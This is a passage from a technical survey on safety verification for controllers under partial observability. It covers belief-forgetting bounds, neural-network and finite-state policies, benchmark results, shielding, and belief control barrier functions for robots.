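| Viewer, advertisements | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Pump, run | 1 | 1.62 |
| Pump, repair | 1 | 0.17 |

The two conditions succeed in different cases. Birkhoff's factor holds for every record and proves forgetting for both of the viewer's actions. The Dobrushin product holds only on average and fails when the broadcaster shows no advertisements, but it proves that a repair makes the pump's starting belief almost irrelevant, even though the transition matrix contains a zero.

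Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, obtain forgetting from the sensor alone. Their assumption, *$\gamma$-observability* (this $\gamma$ is not the discount factor), requires that if two beliefs differ by some amount in total variation, the observation probabilities they predict differ by at least $\gamma$ times that amount. The transitions can be arbitrary, so the result covers the permanent fault. According to the version of the theorem in *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022), the expected error is at most $\varepsilon$ if the history length is at least

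$$L = C \cdot \min\left\{ \frac{\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon\phi}\,\log\frac{\log(1/\phi)}{\varepsilon}}{\gamma^2},\ \frac{\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon\phi}}{\gamma^4} \right\}.$$

$C$ is a constant, and the true belief gives each state at most $1/\phi$ times the probability that the approximate starting belief gives it. If the approximate belief starts uniform, $1/\phi$ is the number of states, so the required history length grows only logarithmically with that number. Planning then takes *quasipolynomial* time, meaning that the exponent grows like a power of the logarithm of the problem size. Golowich and colleagues prove that this is essentially the best possible running time under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logical problems. They also show that a weaker form of observability is not enough.

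The theorem is more useful for large models than for small ones. The viewer's sensor has $\gamma \approx 0.127$, because medium interest produces nearly the same observations as a mixture of 40% low and 60% high. For an error of 0.1, the formula requires a history of about $500\,C$ steps. The Hilbert bound requires only ten steps and holds on every record.

### Stability without safety

A stable system can pass through an unsafe state before it settles. With $c = 2$, the matrix $A$ at the start of this section turns $(0,1)$ into $(2,0)$ and then into zero. If neither number may exceed 1.5, the system is unsafe after one step, although it reaches its resting point after two.

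When beliefs forget their starting point, different starting points lead to similar results, but those results may all be unsafe. In the viewer's model, beliefs forget at a guaranteed rate under every policy, yet the probability of high interest still rises to almost 0.90 on some records. If the limit were 0.85, this violation could not be detected from the contraction factor, and a reachability or barrier calculation would still be necessary.

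## Policies that are neural networks or have memory

The pump's repair rule has one boundary, at a fault probability of 0.5, so the proofs could treat each side separately. A trained neural network's boundaries are determined by its weights but not stated explicitly. Some policies also keep their own memory instead of computing a belief. Both kinds of policy still form a switched system with the world they act on, but a verifier first has to work out the switching rule.

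### A network as a switching law

Many networks consist of *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit in the first layer therefore switches between zero and positive output at a flat boundary in the belief simplex. Wherever the same units in the whole network are positive, every output is a linear function of the belief. The last layer gives each action a score, and the policy takes the action with the highest score. Comparing these linear scores adds more flat boundaries, so the network divides the simplex into polytopes and the policy takes one action in each.

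A planner's alpha-vectors also give a policy of this form, but a network usually has many more pieces. The viewer's beliefs form a triangle, and $m$ straight lines cut a triangle into at most $1 + m + m(m-1)/2$ pieces. One layer of 20 units can therefore produce 211 pieces, and a layer of 64 can produce 2,081, before the comparison of scores cuts them further. With several layers, the boundaries of later units bend wherever they cross those of earlier ones. A network of 100 units has $2^{100}$ conceivable patterns of zero and positive units, but most never occur.

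For a small network, a program can list the pieces and propagate polytopes through them, as it can for a planner's policy. For a larger network, it has to bound the scores over a set of beliefs without listing the pieces.

### One closed-loop step

Suppose a network for the pump computes the score

$$s(b) = \max(0,\ 4b - 0.8) - \max(0,\ 2b + 0.2)$$

from the fault probability $b$, and orders a repair when $s(b) \ge 0$. For $b \ge 0.2$, the score equals $2b - 1$, and below that it is negative. The network therefore follows the familiar rule of repairing when $b \ge 0.5$, but a verifier doesn't know this in advance. One step of verification has four parts:

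1. Enclose the current beliefs in a simple set. Let this be the interval from 0.32 to 0.42.
2. Bound the network's output on that set. The first unit lies between 0.48 and 0.88 and the second between 0.84 and 1.04, so the score lies between $-0.56$ and $0.04$.
3. Apply every action that the bounds don't rule out. The upper bound is positive, so the verifier has to consider repairing as well as running the pump.
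4. Enclose all the resulting beliefs in a new set. If an alarm follows, running the pump gives beliefs from 0.814 to 0.867, and repairing it gives beliefs from 0.209 to 0.260. The smallest interval containing both extends from 0.209 to 0.867.

The true score on the first interval lies between $-0.36$ and $-0.16$, so the network never orders a repair there. The computed bounds are too wide because step 2 combines the largest value of one unit with the smallest value of the other, although no single belief produces both. The table continues the calculation for three alarms in a row.

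| Alarms | Beliefs that occur | Enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.320 to 0.420 | 0.320 to 0.420 |
| 1 | 0.814 to 0.867 | 0.209 to 0.867 |
| 2 | 0.415 to 0.432 | 0.146 to 0.982 |
| 3 | 0.865 to 0.872 | 0.106 to 0.998 |

The true interval shrinks from a width of 0.1 to less than 0.01, while the enclosure grows to 0.89. After two alarms, the enclosure contains beliefs above the limit of 0.9, although beliefs under this policy never exceed that limit from such a start. The enclosure grows because of the switching. One undecided action puts beliefs on both sides of the boundary into the same interval, and both actions then remain possible at every later step.

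Either of two changes removes the error. Splitting the starting interval in half makes the bounds tight enough to rule out the wrong action at all three steps. The verifier can instead keep each unit's output as a formula in $b$. Both units are positive on the whole first interval, so the formulas combine to exactly $2b - 1$, and the upper bound falls to $-0.16$. Where a unit changes from zero to positive inside the interval, tools replace it with a linear upper bound and a linear lower bound, which loses some precision. If the beliefs lie on both sides of the policy's boundary, tighter bounds can't help, and the verifier has to split the set at the boundary.

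### The annual competition

Research on such loops mostly concerns physical systems. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) uses the term *neural network control system* for a network that controls a plant described by differential equations or a hybrid automaton. The annual competition ARCH-COMP has a category for these systems. In its eighth round, four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, attempted 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, July 2026).

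None of the benchmarks has a belief as its state. The networks have no memory, and they read exact values from the plant, such as positions and velocities, with no noisy sensor or estimator in between. The table lists selected results.

| Benchmark | Plant variables | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | All four tools prove safety, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | CORA proves it in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 min; JuliaReach undecided |
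| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Three tools find a violation |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 1 s | CROWN-Reach proves it in 67 s, JuliaReach in 14 min; CORA undecided |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s | CROWN-Reach proves it in 135 s, CORA in 412 s; JuliaReach fails |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | All four tools prove it, in 2 to 33 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s | CORA proves it for a smaller starting set |
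| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Unsolved |

The number of variables doesn't predict how hard a system is to verify. The docking spacecraft is harder than the quadrotor, which has three times as many variables. The spacecraft's simulated runs look stable, but CORA's enclosure of its reachable states grows without limit. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. JuliaReach verifies the docking benchmark when the range of starting velocities is half as wide. For the cart-pole, which makes a control decision every 0.02 seconds, CORA needs each side of the starting set cut to 40% of its length, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

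The two navigation networks have the same size and task, but one was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other with a method that updates the weights on sets of states instead of single points. CORA takes 412 seconds on the first network and 2.3 seconds on the second, a larger speedup than any change of tool gives on that benchmark. All the networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The pattern of solved and unsolved cases is essentially the same as in 2025.

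The benchmark closest to a belief policy is VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision avoidance system that issues one of nine instructions to the pilot every second. It uses nine ReLU networks with five layers of 20 units, and the previous instruction determines which network chooses the next instruction, so the controller is a neural switching law with a small memory. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA and JuliaReach had no built-in support for this combination and needed custom algorithms. CROWN-Reach bounds the nine scores at each step and checks that only one instruction is possible, which avoids the kind of growth seen in the pump example.

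The official requirement is that the aircraft stay apart for ten steps, whichever accelerations the pilot chooses from those the instructions allow. The tools checked simpler versions in which the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration or always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closest together. With the middle acceleration, they proved safety for two of the four starting climb rates and found violations for the other two. With the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety for only one of the four. Even that proof doesn't cover every choice the pilot could make, because a different acceleration now can lead to different instructions later.

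Timing assumptions can also change the verification result. Three tools hold the network's output constant between decisions and prove the single-pendulum benchmark safe. The fourth, immrax, models the network as reacting continuously and finds a violation. A belief changes only when a new reading arrives, so a verifier for belief policies should model decisions as separate steps.

### Networks that interpret the sensor

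A neural network can also turn camera images or other raw signals into the observations that update the belief. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms*. In their model, the world has a continuous hidden state, a trained classifier maps that state to one of finitely many labels, and the agent chooses its action based on its beliefs and the labels. If the classifier is a ReLU network, the states that produce a given label form a union of polyhedra, which a program can compute once, before planning starts.

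Because each state has exactly one label, an observation rules out some states and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. Suppose a car is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 metres from a wall, and the classifier outputs "near" below 4 metres and "far" otherwise. After "near", the belief is uniform between 0 and 4 metres. If the car then reverses by one metre and the label changes to "far", the car must be between 4 and 5 metres away. Yan and colleagues represent beliefs either as samples, called particles, or as uniform distributions over regions like these. They compute lower and upper bounds on the best discounted reward by dividing the continuous space into finer and finer polyhedra.

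Tests on car parking and aircraft collision avoidance showed that values computed from regions were less sensitive to disturbances than those computed from particles. The method also gave tighter lower bounds than SARSOP, a standard planner applied to a finite version of the problem, but needed more computing time for the polyhedra. Its main restriction is the assumption that each state has only one label. In practice, two images taken from the same position can differ in lighting or weather and receive different labels. A model that allows this needs label probabilities for each state, and the belief update then weights states as well as excluding them.

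### Verifying a controller with its estimator

Many controllers act on a single best estimate $\hat x$ of the state instead of a full distribution. An *output-feedback* controller receives only sensor readings, so verification must track the true state and the estimate together. A proof that assumes the controller receives the true state can fail when the controller uses an estimate instead.

Take a plant with $x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t$, where the controller sets $u_t = -\hat x_t$. The estimator predicts the next state and corrects it by 0.7 times the difference between the sensor reading and its estimate. With $e = x - \hat x$ for the estimation error and $v$ for the sensor's error, the loop becomes

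$$x_{t+1} = 0.2\,x_t + e_t, \qquad e_{t+1} = 0.5\,e_t - 0.7\,v_t .$$

Suppose $x$ starts between $-1$ and $1$ and must stay between $-1.1$ and $1.1$. A controller that acts on the true value of $x$ reduces it to a fifth of its size at every step, so the system is safe. But if the controller instead acts on an estimate that starts at zero, and $x$ starts at 1, it does nothing in the first step and $x$ rises past the limit to 1.2. The system does satisfy a weaker limit. If the sensor's error never exceeds 0.5, then $x$ and the estimate's error $e$ always stay within $|x| \le 1.25$ and $|e| \le 1$, because $0.2 \times 1.25 + 1 = 1.25$ and $0.5 + 0.35 = 0.85$.

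When networks replace the controller, the estimator or both, the verifier bounds their outputs over boxes of $x$ and $e$, as in the pump example. A full estimator doubles the number of continuous variables, so a 12-variable quadrotor has 24. An exact Bayesian belief avoids this doubling because it gives the distribution of the hidden state. An approximate belief doesn't give that distribution exactly, so a guarantee about the world has to cover the hidden state and the approximation together.

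### Memory in place of a belief

This joint verification is straightforward when the policy is a *finite-state controller*, which has a finite set of memory nodes. Given its current node and the latest observation, the controller chooses an action and moves to the next node. If the model has $n$ hidden states and the controller has $k$ nodes, together they form a Markov chain with at most $nk$ states. A model checker can compute the probability of danger in that chain in polynomial time, although finding the best policy for the same model is undecidable.

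If a pump operator repairs only after two alarms in a row, the policy needs two nodes, one for a pending alarm and one for everything else, so the chain has four states. If the pump starts in working order, the probability that it is faulty rises each hour and approaches 0.130. This value is exact, and the calculation uses no beliefs.

However, it is an average over all records. If alarms and quiet hours alternate, the controller never orders a repair, even though an alarm raises the odds of a fault by more than a quiet hour lowers them. After nine such hours, starting with an alarm, the fault probability is 0.93, and it can get arbitrarily close to 1 if the pattern continues. To find such records, a verifier can compute the belief alongside the controller, even though the controller doesn't use it. The memory node and the belief then form a hybrid system in Henzinger's sense, in which the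 node is discrete and the belief is continuous.

### Extracting controllers from recurrent networks

The memory of a recurrent network is a vector of real numbers, so it has infinitely many possible values. Searching directly for a finite-state controller avoids the network, but *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that this search generally needs memory exponential in the number of hidden states. Researchers have therefore trained a network, then extracted a small controller from it.

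Carr, Jansen and Topcu describe an early version of this method in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020). They insert a narrow layer into the trained network that rounds each of $B$ numbers to $-1$, 0 or 1, so the memory can take at most $3^B$ values. They then run the network in simulation, treat each memory value that occurs as a node, and record how observations and actions move the network between nodes. Finally, they use PRISM to verify the resulting controller on the POMDP.

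If the controller fails, the procedure examines the memory nodes and hidden states that matter most for the failure. If the action choices there are close to random, the network has probably seen too few similar situations, so the procedure trains it further. If the choices are decisive, the procedure adds memory nodes to the controller. One passage of the paper reverses this rule, but the formulas and the worked example follow the version given here. In the example, three states look identical, and the policy has to reach a goal with probability at least 0.9. A controller with one node that always moves up reaches it with probability one third. Its choices are decisive, so the procedure adds a second node, and a controller that alternates between up and down meets the requirement.

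The largest test had 160,000 states and took about two and a quarter hours. It produced a nine-node controller that had a 0.98 probability of reaching the target without hitting an obstacle. PRISM's own POMDP method ran out of memory on the same model. Carr and colleagues describe their results as within 2% of the optimum, but for two smaller problems they report expected costs of 13.29 and 5.91, which are about 10% and 9% higher than the 12.04 and 5.42 from an exact solver.

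More recent work has improved both the training and the extraction. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) train a recurrent network by reinforcement learning on a fast simulator for about 23 minutes. They then train a second network to imitate it, limiting the second network's memory to a chosen number of possible values. They query this second network once for every pair of memory value and observation to get the complete controller, which Storm evaluates. The table compares the results with SAYNT, a solver that combines belief exploration with a search over controllers and had 30 minutes per model. Higher values are better, and those in the last three rows are probabilities.

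| Model | States | Network, simulated | Extracted controller, verified | SAYNT, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −48.17 | −48.70 | −36.91 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −12.56 | −12.71 | −16.12 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

All of these controllers have three memory nodes. On the larger models, they perform nearly as well as the network and clearly better than SAYNT, which does better on the smallest. Extraction works less well when one policy has to handle a family of models. On one such family, the gap between network and controller widened as the network improved, and Hudák and colleagues traced the gap to the controller's limited memory.

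The guarantee covers the extracted controller, not the network, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy the controller. The drone controller reaches its goal with probability 0.58 in the model, whereas the network's 0.61 is an estimate from simulated runs. The sampled certificates of Prashant and Easwaran apply to the trained network, but they are functions of a fully observed state and hold only up to a tolerance.

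### Learning a controller from a planner

A sampling-based planner can take the network's place. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) presents CPLUS, a method that queries the planner DESPOT for its actions after particular histories and builds a controller from them. Two histories lead to the same memory node as long as the planner's actions match after every continuation tried so far. Storm then checks the controller. If the controller misses the required safety probability, Storm returns a set of unsafe runs, and CPLUS searches them for a point where the planner would have acted differently. CPLUS uses that difference to identify which histories need separate nodes.

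In the paper's example, a robot on a grid sees only the colour of its cell, and each move succeeds with probability 0.9. The robot has to avoid bad cells and the edge of the grid with probability above 0.7. The first controller has one node and always moves right. Storm finds that four successful moves take the robot off the grid, which happens with probability $0.9^4 = 0.656$, more than the permitted 0.3. The planner would have turned upwards after three moves, so CPLUS adds nodes that count the moves. The second controller has four nodes and stays safe with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$.

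Any controller that CPLUS returns is correct for the model, even if the planner guides it poorly. The planner, DESPOT, can give too little weight to later accidents because it discounts the future by a factor of 0.95 per step, so an accident after 100 steps counts only 0.6% as much as an immediate one. CPLUS is certain to finish if the planner's policy is safe enough and needs only finite memory.

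Chakraborty and colleagues also state a theorem that if some policy keeps the system safe forever with probability above $\alpha$, then some policy with finite memory does too, so it is enough to search for finite-state controllers. The theorem is true, but the published proof relies on a false lemma. Let $W$ be the set of beliefs from which some policy is safe with certainty. Under the lemma, a run has probability zero of staying safe forever without its belief ever entering $W$.

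A machine that is faulty with probability 0.001 is a counterexample. If it is faulty, it breaks down each hour with probability one half, and otherwise it never breaks down. Each hour without a breakdown makes a fault less likely but never rules it out, so the belief never enters $W$. Yet the machine runs safely forever with probability 0.999.

A weaker statement is enough to repair the proof. On runs that stay safe, the probability of remaining safe, given the record so far, tends to 1. If there are finitely many hidden states, nearly all of the belief must eventually lie on a set of states from which a single policy is safe with certainty. A controller can follow the original policy for a long but finite time, then switch to the policy for that set and ignore the small probability that the state is outside it. Switching late enough makes the loss small enough to keep the overall probability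 of safety above $\alpha$.

In the experiments, CPLUS had ten minutes per problem. One task requires the robot to move right 50 times and then turn, which it can do only by counting. CPLUS found a 53-node controller in 139 seconds, while PAYNT, a tool that searches through controllers of increasing size, found none. Storm's belief exploration solved the same task in a second. On five random 20-by-20 grids with a required safety probability of 0.5, however, PAYNT solved four with a single-node controller, CPLUS solved none, and Storm explored millions of beliefs without finding a policy with a safety probability above zero.

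In the main results, CPLUS solved only benchmarks that PAYNT or Storm also solved alone. The experiments therefore support Chakraborty and colleagues' recommendation to run CPLUS alongside other tools, but they don't show that it solves problems the others can't. CPLUS also slows down as the number of possible observations grows.

### Shielding

A designer can also leave the network unverified and restrict its actions. A *shield* removes unsafe actions before the learner chooses, both during training and afterwards. Under partial observability, the shield can't check the state, so it tracks the *support* of the belief, the set of states that still have positive probability.

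A program constructs the shield by starting with every support that contains no unsafe state. It removes a support if each available action has some possible reading that leads to a support outside the collection, and repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining supports correspond to the set $W$. At each one, the shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to stay within the collection, and at least one action is always permitted. The calculation depends only on which transitions and readings are possible, so errors in their probabilities don't affect it. With $n$ states there are up to $2^n - 1$ supports, which is 7 for the viewer and about a million for 20 states.

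In the row of four states from Ding and colleagues, only the middle two are safe, and the actions the shield can permit depend on the sensor's accuracy. If the system starts in one of the middle states and the sensor is always right, the reading "left" identifies the left middle state, and the shield permits only a move to the right. If the sensor is right 90% of the time, both middle states remain possible after any reading. A move in either direction might then leave the safe region, so the shield cannot permit any action.

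Suppose the unsafe event is running the pump while it is faulty. If the pump is certainly working, a shield based on supports lets the operator run it for one hour. After that, a fault is always possible, because no reading rules it out and a repair can fail. The shield therefore permits only repairs from then on, which is safe but useless because the pump never runs again.

A shield with a threshold on the belief is more practical. If it blocks running the pump whenever $b \ge 0.5$, the proof that the belief stays between 0 and 0.9 holds for any learner, because repairing the pump earlier than necessary only lowers the belief. The network can have any size or memory, and retraining it requires no new proof as long as the shield stays in place.

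## Safety filters for continuous beliefs

The pump's shield can only swap one action for another, but a robot chooses speeds or thrusts from a continuous range, so a safety filter can correct them slightly. The robot's motors act and its uncertainty grows continuously, while position fixes or camera images may arrive only a few times a second. Its belief therefore flows between measurements and jumps when one arrives. This makes the belief a hybrid system in the full sense, like Henzinger's thermostat, whereas the beliefs in earlier sections only jumped.

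### Flow and jump

Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, illustrate this with a drone that moves along a line towards a wall at 2 metres. The drone's belief about its position is Gaussian, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If it flies at speed $u$ and random disturbances add variance at a rate $Q$, then between measurements

$$\dot\mu = u, \qquad \frac{d(\sigma^2)}{dt} = Q .$$

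A position reading $z$ with noise variance $r$ makes both quantities jump:

$$\mu^+ = \mu + K(z-\mu), \qquad (\sigma^2)^+ = (1-K)\,\sigma^2, \qquad K = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + r}.$$

The variance after a sensor reading is known in advance, but the mean depends on the reading. With $n$ state variables, the mean and covariance together have $n(n+3)/2$ distinct entries, or 90 for a quadrotor with 12 variables. If the motion or sensor model is nonlinear, an extended Kalman filter linearizes it around the mean, so the belief is no longer exact.

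A particle filter represents the belief by $N$ sampled states, so it can represent a belief split between two rooms, which a Gaussian can't because it has only one peak. Between measurements, every particle moves under the robot's control input with its own random noise. When a measurement arrives, the filter weights each particle by the likelihood of the measurement and draws $N$ new particles in proportion to the weights. The belief state stacks all the particles into one vector with $N \times n$ entries.

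### Correcting an action with a barrier function

Let $h(x)$ be a function that is non-negative exactly at the safe states. (The sign convention is the reverse of the one for barrier certificates.) If the robot moves according to $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, then $h$ is a *control barrier function* if at every safe state some available action $u$ satisfies

$$\nabla h(x) \cdot \bigl(f(x) + g(x)\,u\bigr) \ge -h(x).$$

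The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. It may be negative, but less and less so as $h$ approaches zero, so $h$ stays above $h(0)\,e^{-t}$ and the robot never leaves the safe set. The condition describes which actions are acceptable at the present state, and a safety filter picks the one closest to the action $u_{\text{ref}}$ that the policy proposes:

$$\min_u\ \lVert u - u_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the condition above.}$$

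This is a quadratic programme, because the objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in $u$. It has one unknown for each of the robot's controls, often two to four in total, so a computer can solve it hundreds of times a second.

Vahs, Pek and Tumova apply the same condition to the belief. To keep the probability of being past the wall at or below 1%, the mean has to stay 2.33 standard deviations away from it, which gives

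$$h(\mu,\sigma) = 2 - \mu - 2.33\,\sigma .$$

(The printed formula for the drone has a plus sign before the last term, which would let the mean go past the wall.) Along the flow, $h$ changes at the rate $-u - 2.33\,Q/(2\sigma)$, so the filter limits the speed to

$$u \le h - \frac{2.33\,Q}{2\sigma}.$$

Suppose the mean is 0.5 metres, the variance is 0.3 and $Q$ is 0.04. Then $h$ is 0.226, and the filter reduces a commanded speed of 1 metre per second to 0.14. When $h$ falls below 0.085, the limit becomes negative and the drone must back away even if it was standing still, because its uncertainty is growing towards the wall.

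In one experiment, a safety filter kept a real quadrotor inside a permitted box while a human operator tried to steer it out. The quadrotor flew in the wind of a fan and measured only its velocity, so its position estimate drifted. As the uncertainty grew, the filter moved the quadrotor closer to the centre of the box.

### The jump at a measurement

The filter controls the flow but not the readings. Suppose the drone is exactly at the 1% limit, with its mean at 0.73 metres, and a sensor with noise variance 0.1 takes a reading. The standard deviation falls from 0.55 to 0.27, so the mean could be 0.64 metres further forward without breaking the limit. But the reading also shifts the mean by a random amount with standard deviation 0.47. There is a 9% probability that the mean moves forward by more than 0.64 metres and the new belief breaks the limit.

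Averaged over all possible readings, the risk that the drone has hit the wall is still 1%. But in those 9% of cases the reading shows that the drone is in more danger, and the filter has to recover. The barrier condition guarantees only that, when $h$ is negative, the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-t}$. With ten readings a second, it may shrink by only about 10% before the next one.

Vahs, Pek and Tumova therefore add a margin to $h$ so that a belief inside the resulting smaller set has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of leaving the original set at the next reading. For the drone and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the margin is 0.47 metres, so the mean has to stay below 0.26 metres instead of 0.73. After a jump into the margin, only the 9% bound holds until the belief returns to the smaller set.

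The filter was tested in 100 simulated runs of a wheeled robot passing a round obstacle, with ten readings a second and a collision limit of 1%. The competing methods were an earlier stochastic barrier function that assumes continuous measurements, and model predictive control, which optimises a whole sequence of future actions at each step.

| Method | Collisions | Runs with belief outside limit | Time per calculation | Time to goal |
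|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier barrier function | 3 | 6.52% | 0.8 ms | 4.0 s |
| Model predictive control | 3 | 0.78% | 350 ms | 3.4 s |
| Belief barrier, no margin | 1 | 0.42% | 0.8 ms | 4.1 s |
| Belief barrier, margin for 1% | 0 | 0% | 1.7 ms | 4.2 s |

(The percentages in the third column can't be shares of 100 runs, although the text describes them that way. They are more likely shares of time.) The difference in speed is clear, but three collisions versus none in 100 runs is too small a difference to rank the methods by safety. The belief barrier reacts only to the present belief, so the robot reaches the goal later than with a planned sequence. A real quadrotor had no collisions in 20 runs in a U-shaped corridor, but it stopped in front of an obstacle and took 5 to 10 seconds to find a way around it.

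### From Gaussians to particles

*Risk-aware Control for Robots with Non-Gaussian Belief Spaces* (Vahs and Tumova, 2023) extends the filter to beliefs represented by particles. It measures risk by *conditional value-at-risk*, the average of $h$ over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Requiring this average to be non-negative is stricter than limiting the probability of danger to $\alpha$, because the average also depends on how bad the worst outcomes are.

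The average over particles only estimates the average over the true belief. In a test where the exact belief was known, the estimate from 100 particles was too optimistic every time, and the estimate from 5,000 particles was too optimistic in 54% of cases. Vahs and Tumova replace the estimate with a statistical lower bound, which subtracts an allowance for the limited number of samples. In the same test, the bound was never too optimistic, and it fell below the true value by an average of 0.18 with 100 particles and 0.015 with 5,000.

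They then simulated a robot that starts in one of two places and measures its distance from an antenna once a second. In 100 runs with 1,000 particles, a filter that used only the mean position led to 46 collisions, and one that used only the most likely particle led to 42. The new filter led to two collisions with $\alpha = 0.2$ and none with $\alpha = 0.05$. A filter that protected a large ball around the mean also led to none, but kept the robot an average of 2.45 from the unsafe area, compared with 1.71. On a real robot with 3,000 to 4,000 particles, the new filter ran 30 times a second and steered the robot further from a forbidden area after the laser scanner was switched off. They did not record the true distance.

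The guarantee for particles assumes that a measurement never takes the belief out of the safe set. The paper calls such an exit highly unlikely, and its example is a particle filter that replaces all particles with copies of the worst one. But the earlier drone calculation shows that even an exact belief can leave the set after an ordinary reading. With the same variance and sensor as before, a belief on the boundary for $\alpha = 0.2$ has a 21% chance of leaving. The assumption is reasonable only for beliefs well inside the safe set, and the safety filter has no margin to keep them there.

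Later, *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (Han, Vahs and Tumova, 2025) adapted belief barriers to moving surroundings. *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (2026) adapted them to random finite sets, which can represent an unknown number of objects.

### Three layers

A safety filter alone can leave a robot unable to reach its goal. If the robot doesn't know where it is, every route may look too risky until it gathers more information. In *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026) divide the work between three controllers. A reference controller steers the mean of the particles towards the goal as if it were the true state. A second controller changes this action as little as possible to make the robot gather information, and a barrier filter then corrects the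 result for safety. The second controller runs at the measurement rate, because the robot gains information only from measurements, while the filter runs faster.

Uncertainty is measured with *conformal prediction*, which needs no assumption about the shape of a distribution. If the true state and $N$ particles are independent draws from the same belief, the true state is equally likely to take any place when all $N+1$ are ranked by distance from the mean. With 1,000 particles, a ball centred on the mean and reaching the 991st closest particle therefore contains the true state with a probability of at least 99%. A 99% bound needs at least 99 particles. The robot counts as localised if the ball's radius is at most a chosen $\varepsilon$.

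The information layer uses a *belief control Lyapunov function* $W$, which is positive while the robot isn't localised and at most zero once it is. At each measurement, some action has to reduce its expected value by a constant factor:

$$\mathbb{E}[W(b_{k+1})] \le c\,W(b_k), \qquad 0 < c < 1.$$

In another version, the expected value of $W$ must fall by a fixed amount $\eta$, or to zero if $W$ is less than $\eta$, which bounds the expected time until the robot is localised. Unlike the tools that require a resting point, $W$ has a set of beliefs as its target, containing every belief in which the robot is localised, wherever it is.

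Reinforcement learning supplies $W$. The learner pays a cost of at least 1 at every step until the robot is localised, and $W$ is the expected total of these costs, with later costs discounted by $\gamma$ per step. If the cost of the present step is 1 or more, the optimal action gives

$$\mathbb{E}[W(b_{k+1})] \le \frac{W(b_k) - 1}{\gamma},$$

which is below $W(b_k)$ as long as $W(b_k) < 1/(1-\gamma)$. The network that represents $W$ processes each particle separately and takes the maximum of each output over all particles, so their order makes no difference.

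The barrier filter applies conformal prediction to the whole interval between measurements. It ranks the particles by the lowest value of $h$ each has reached since the last measurement. For a risk of 1% and 1,000 particles, it imposes the barrier condition on the 991 safest and ignores the other nine. The quadratic programme has many constraints but still only a few unknowns. The theorem guarantees that the true state stays safe until the next measurement with at least 99% probability, provided that the quadratic programme always has a solution.

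### Results against POMDP solvers

This design was compared with two solvers for constrained POMDPs, CPOMCPOW and CPFT-DPW, which search a tree of future actions and readings while the robot is running. In the Lightdark problem, a robot starts anywhere between $-10$ and 10 and has to reach a goal around 0 without passing 10, but its sensor is most accurate at that forbidden boundary. In the Antenna problem, a robot in the plane measures only its distance from an antenna. The table gives results as shares of 100 runs, with a planning step of 0.1 seconds for the solvers.

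| Method | Lightdark: reached goal | Lightdark: stayed safe | Lightdark: both | Antenna: reached goal | Antenna: stayed safe | Antenna: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPOMCPOW | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| CPFT-DPW | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Reference only | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Reference and barrier | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
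| Reference and information | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| All three layers | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The rows with two layers show why the robot needs all three. Without the information layer it rarely reaches the goal in the Antenna problem, and without the barrier it usually enters the forbidden area while looking for information.

With a planning step of 1 second on Lightdark, both solvers reached the goal more often but were less safe. (The paper's text reverses this effect, but its table and explanation support the version given here.) The solvers are at a disadvantage because they solve a different problem, optimising expected reward with a limit on expected cost, and because they plan from scratch, while the layered design uses a function $W$ trained in advance for each environment. The results favour the layered design for these tasks but don't show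 how the solvers would compare with similar preparation.

In a third problem, Bumper, the robot can locate itself only by bumping into walls. The information layer sometimes directed the robot where the filter would not let it go, and the robot stood still. When $W$ stops falling, the controller switches to the action that reduces it fastest. This freed the robot in the example but is not guaranteed to work. The same $W$ also worked for a new task, following a circle, without retraining.

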